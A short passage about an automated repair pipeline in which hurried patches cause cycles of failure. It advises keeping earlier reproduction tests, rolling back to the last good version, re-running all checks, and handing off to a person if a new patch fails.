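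The pipeline can break this cycle by keeping the reproduction test from the first complaint, since only a patch like B passes both tests. But a third fault that neither test covers could start a new cycle, and each hurried patch makes it harder to tell which earlier version was sound. The agent should restore the last good version, if that is safe, before anyone attempts another repair. The new patch should then go through every check and stage again. If it fails too, a person should take over.
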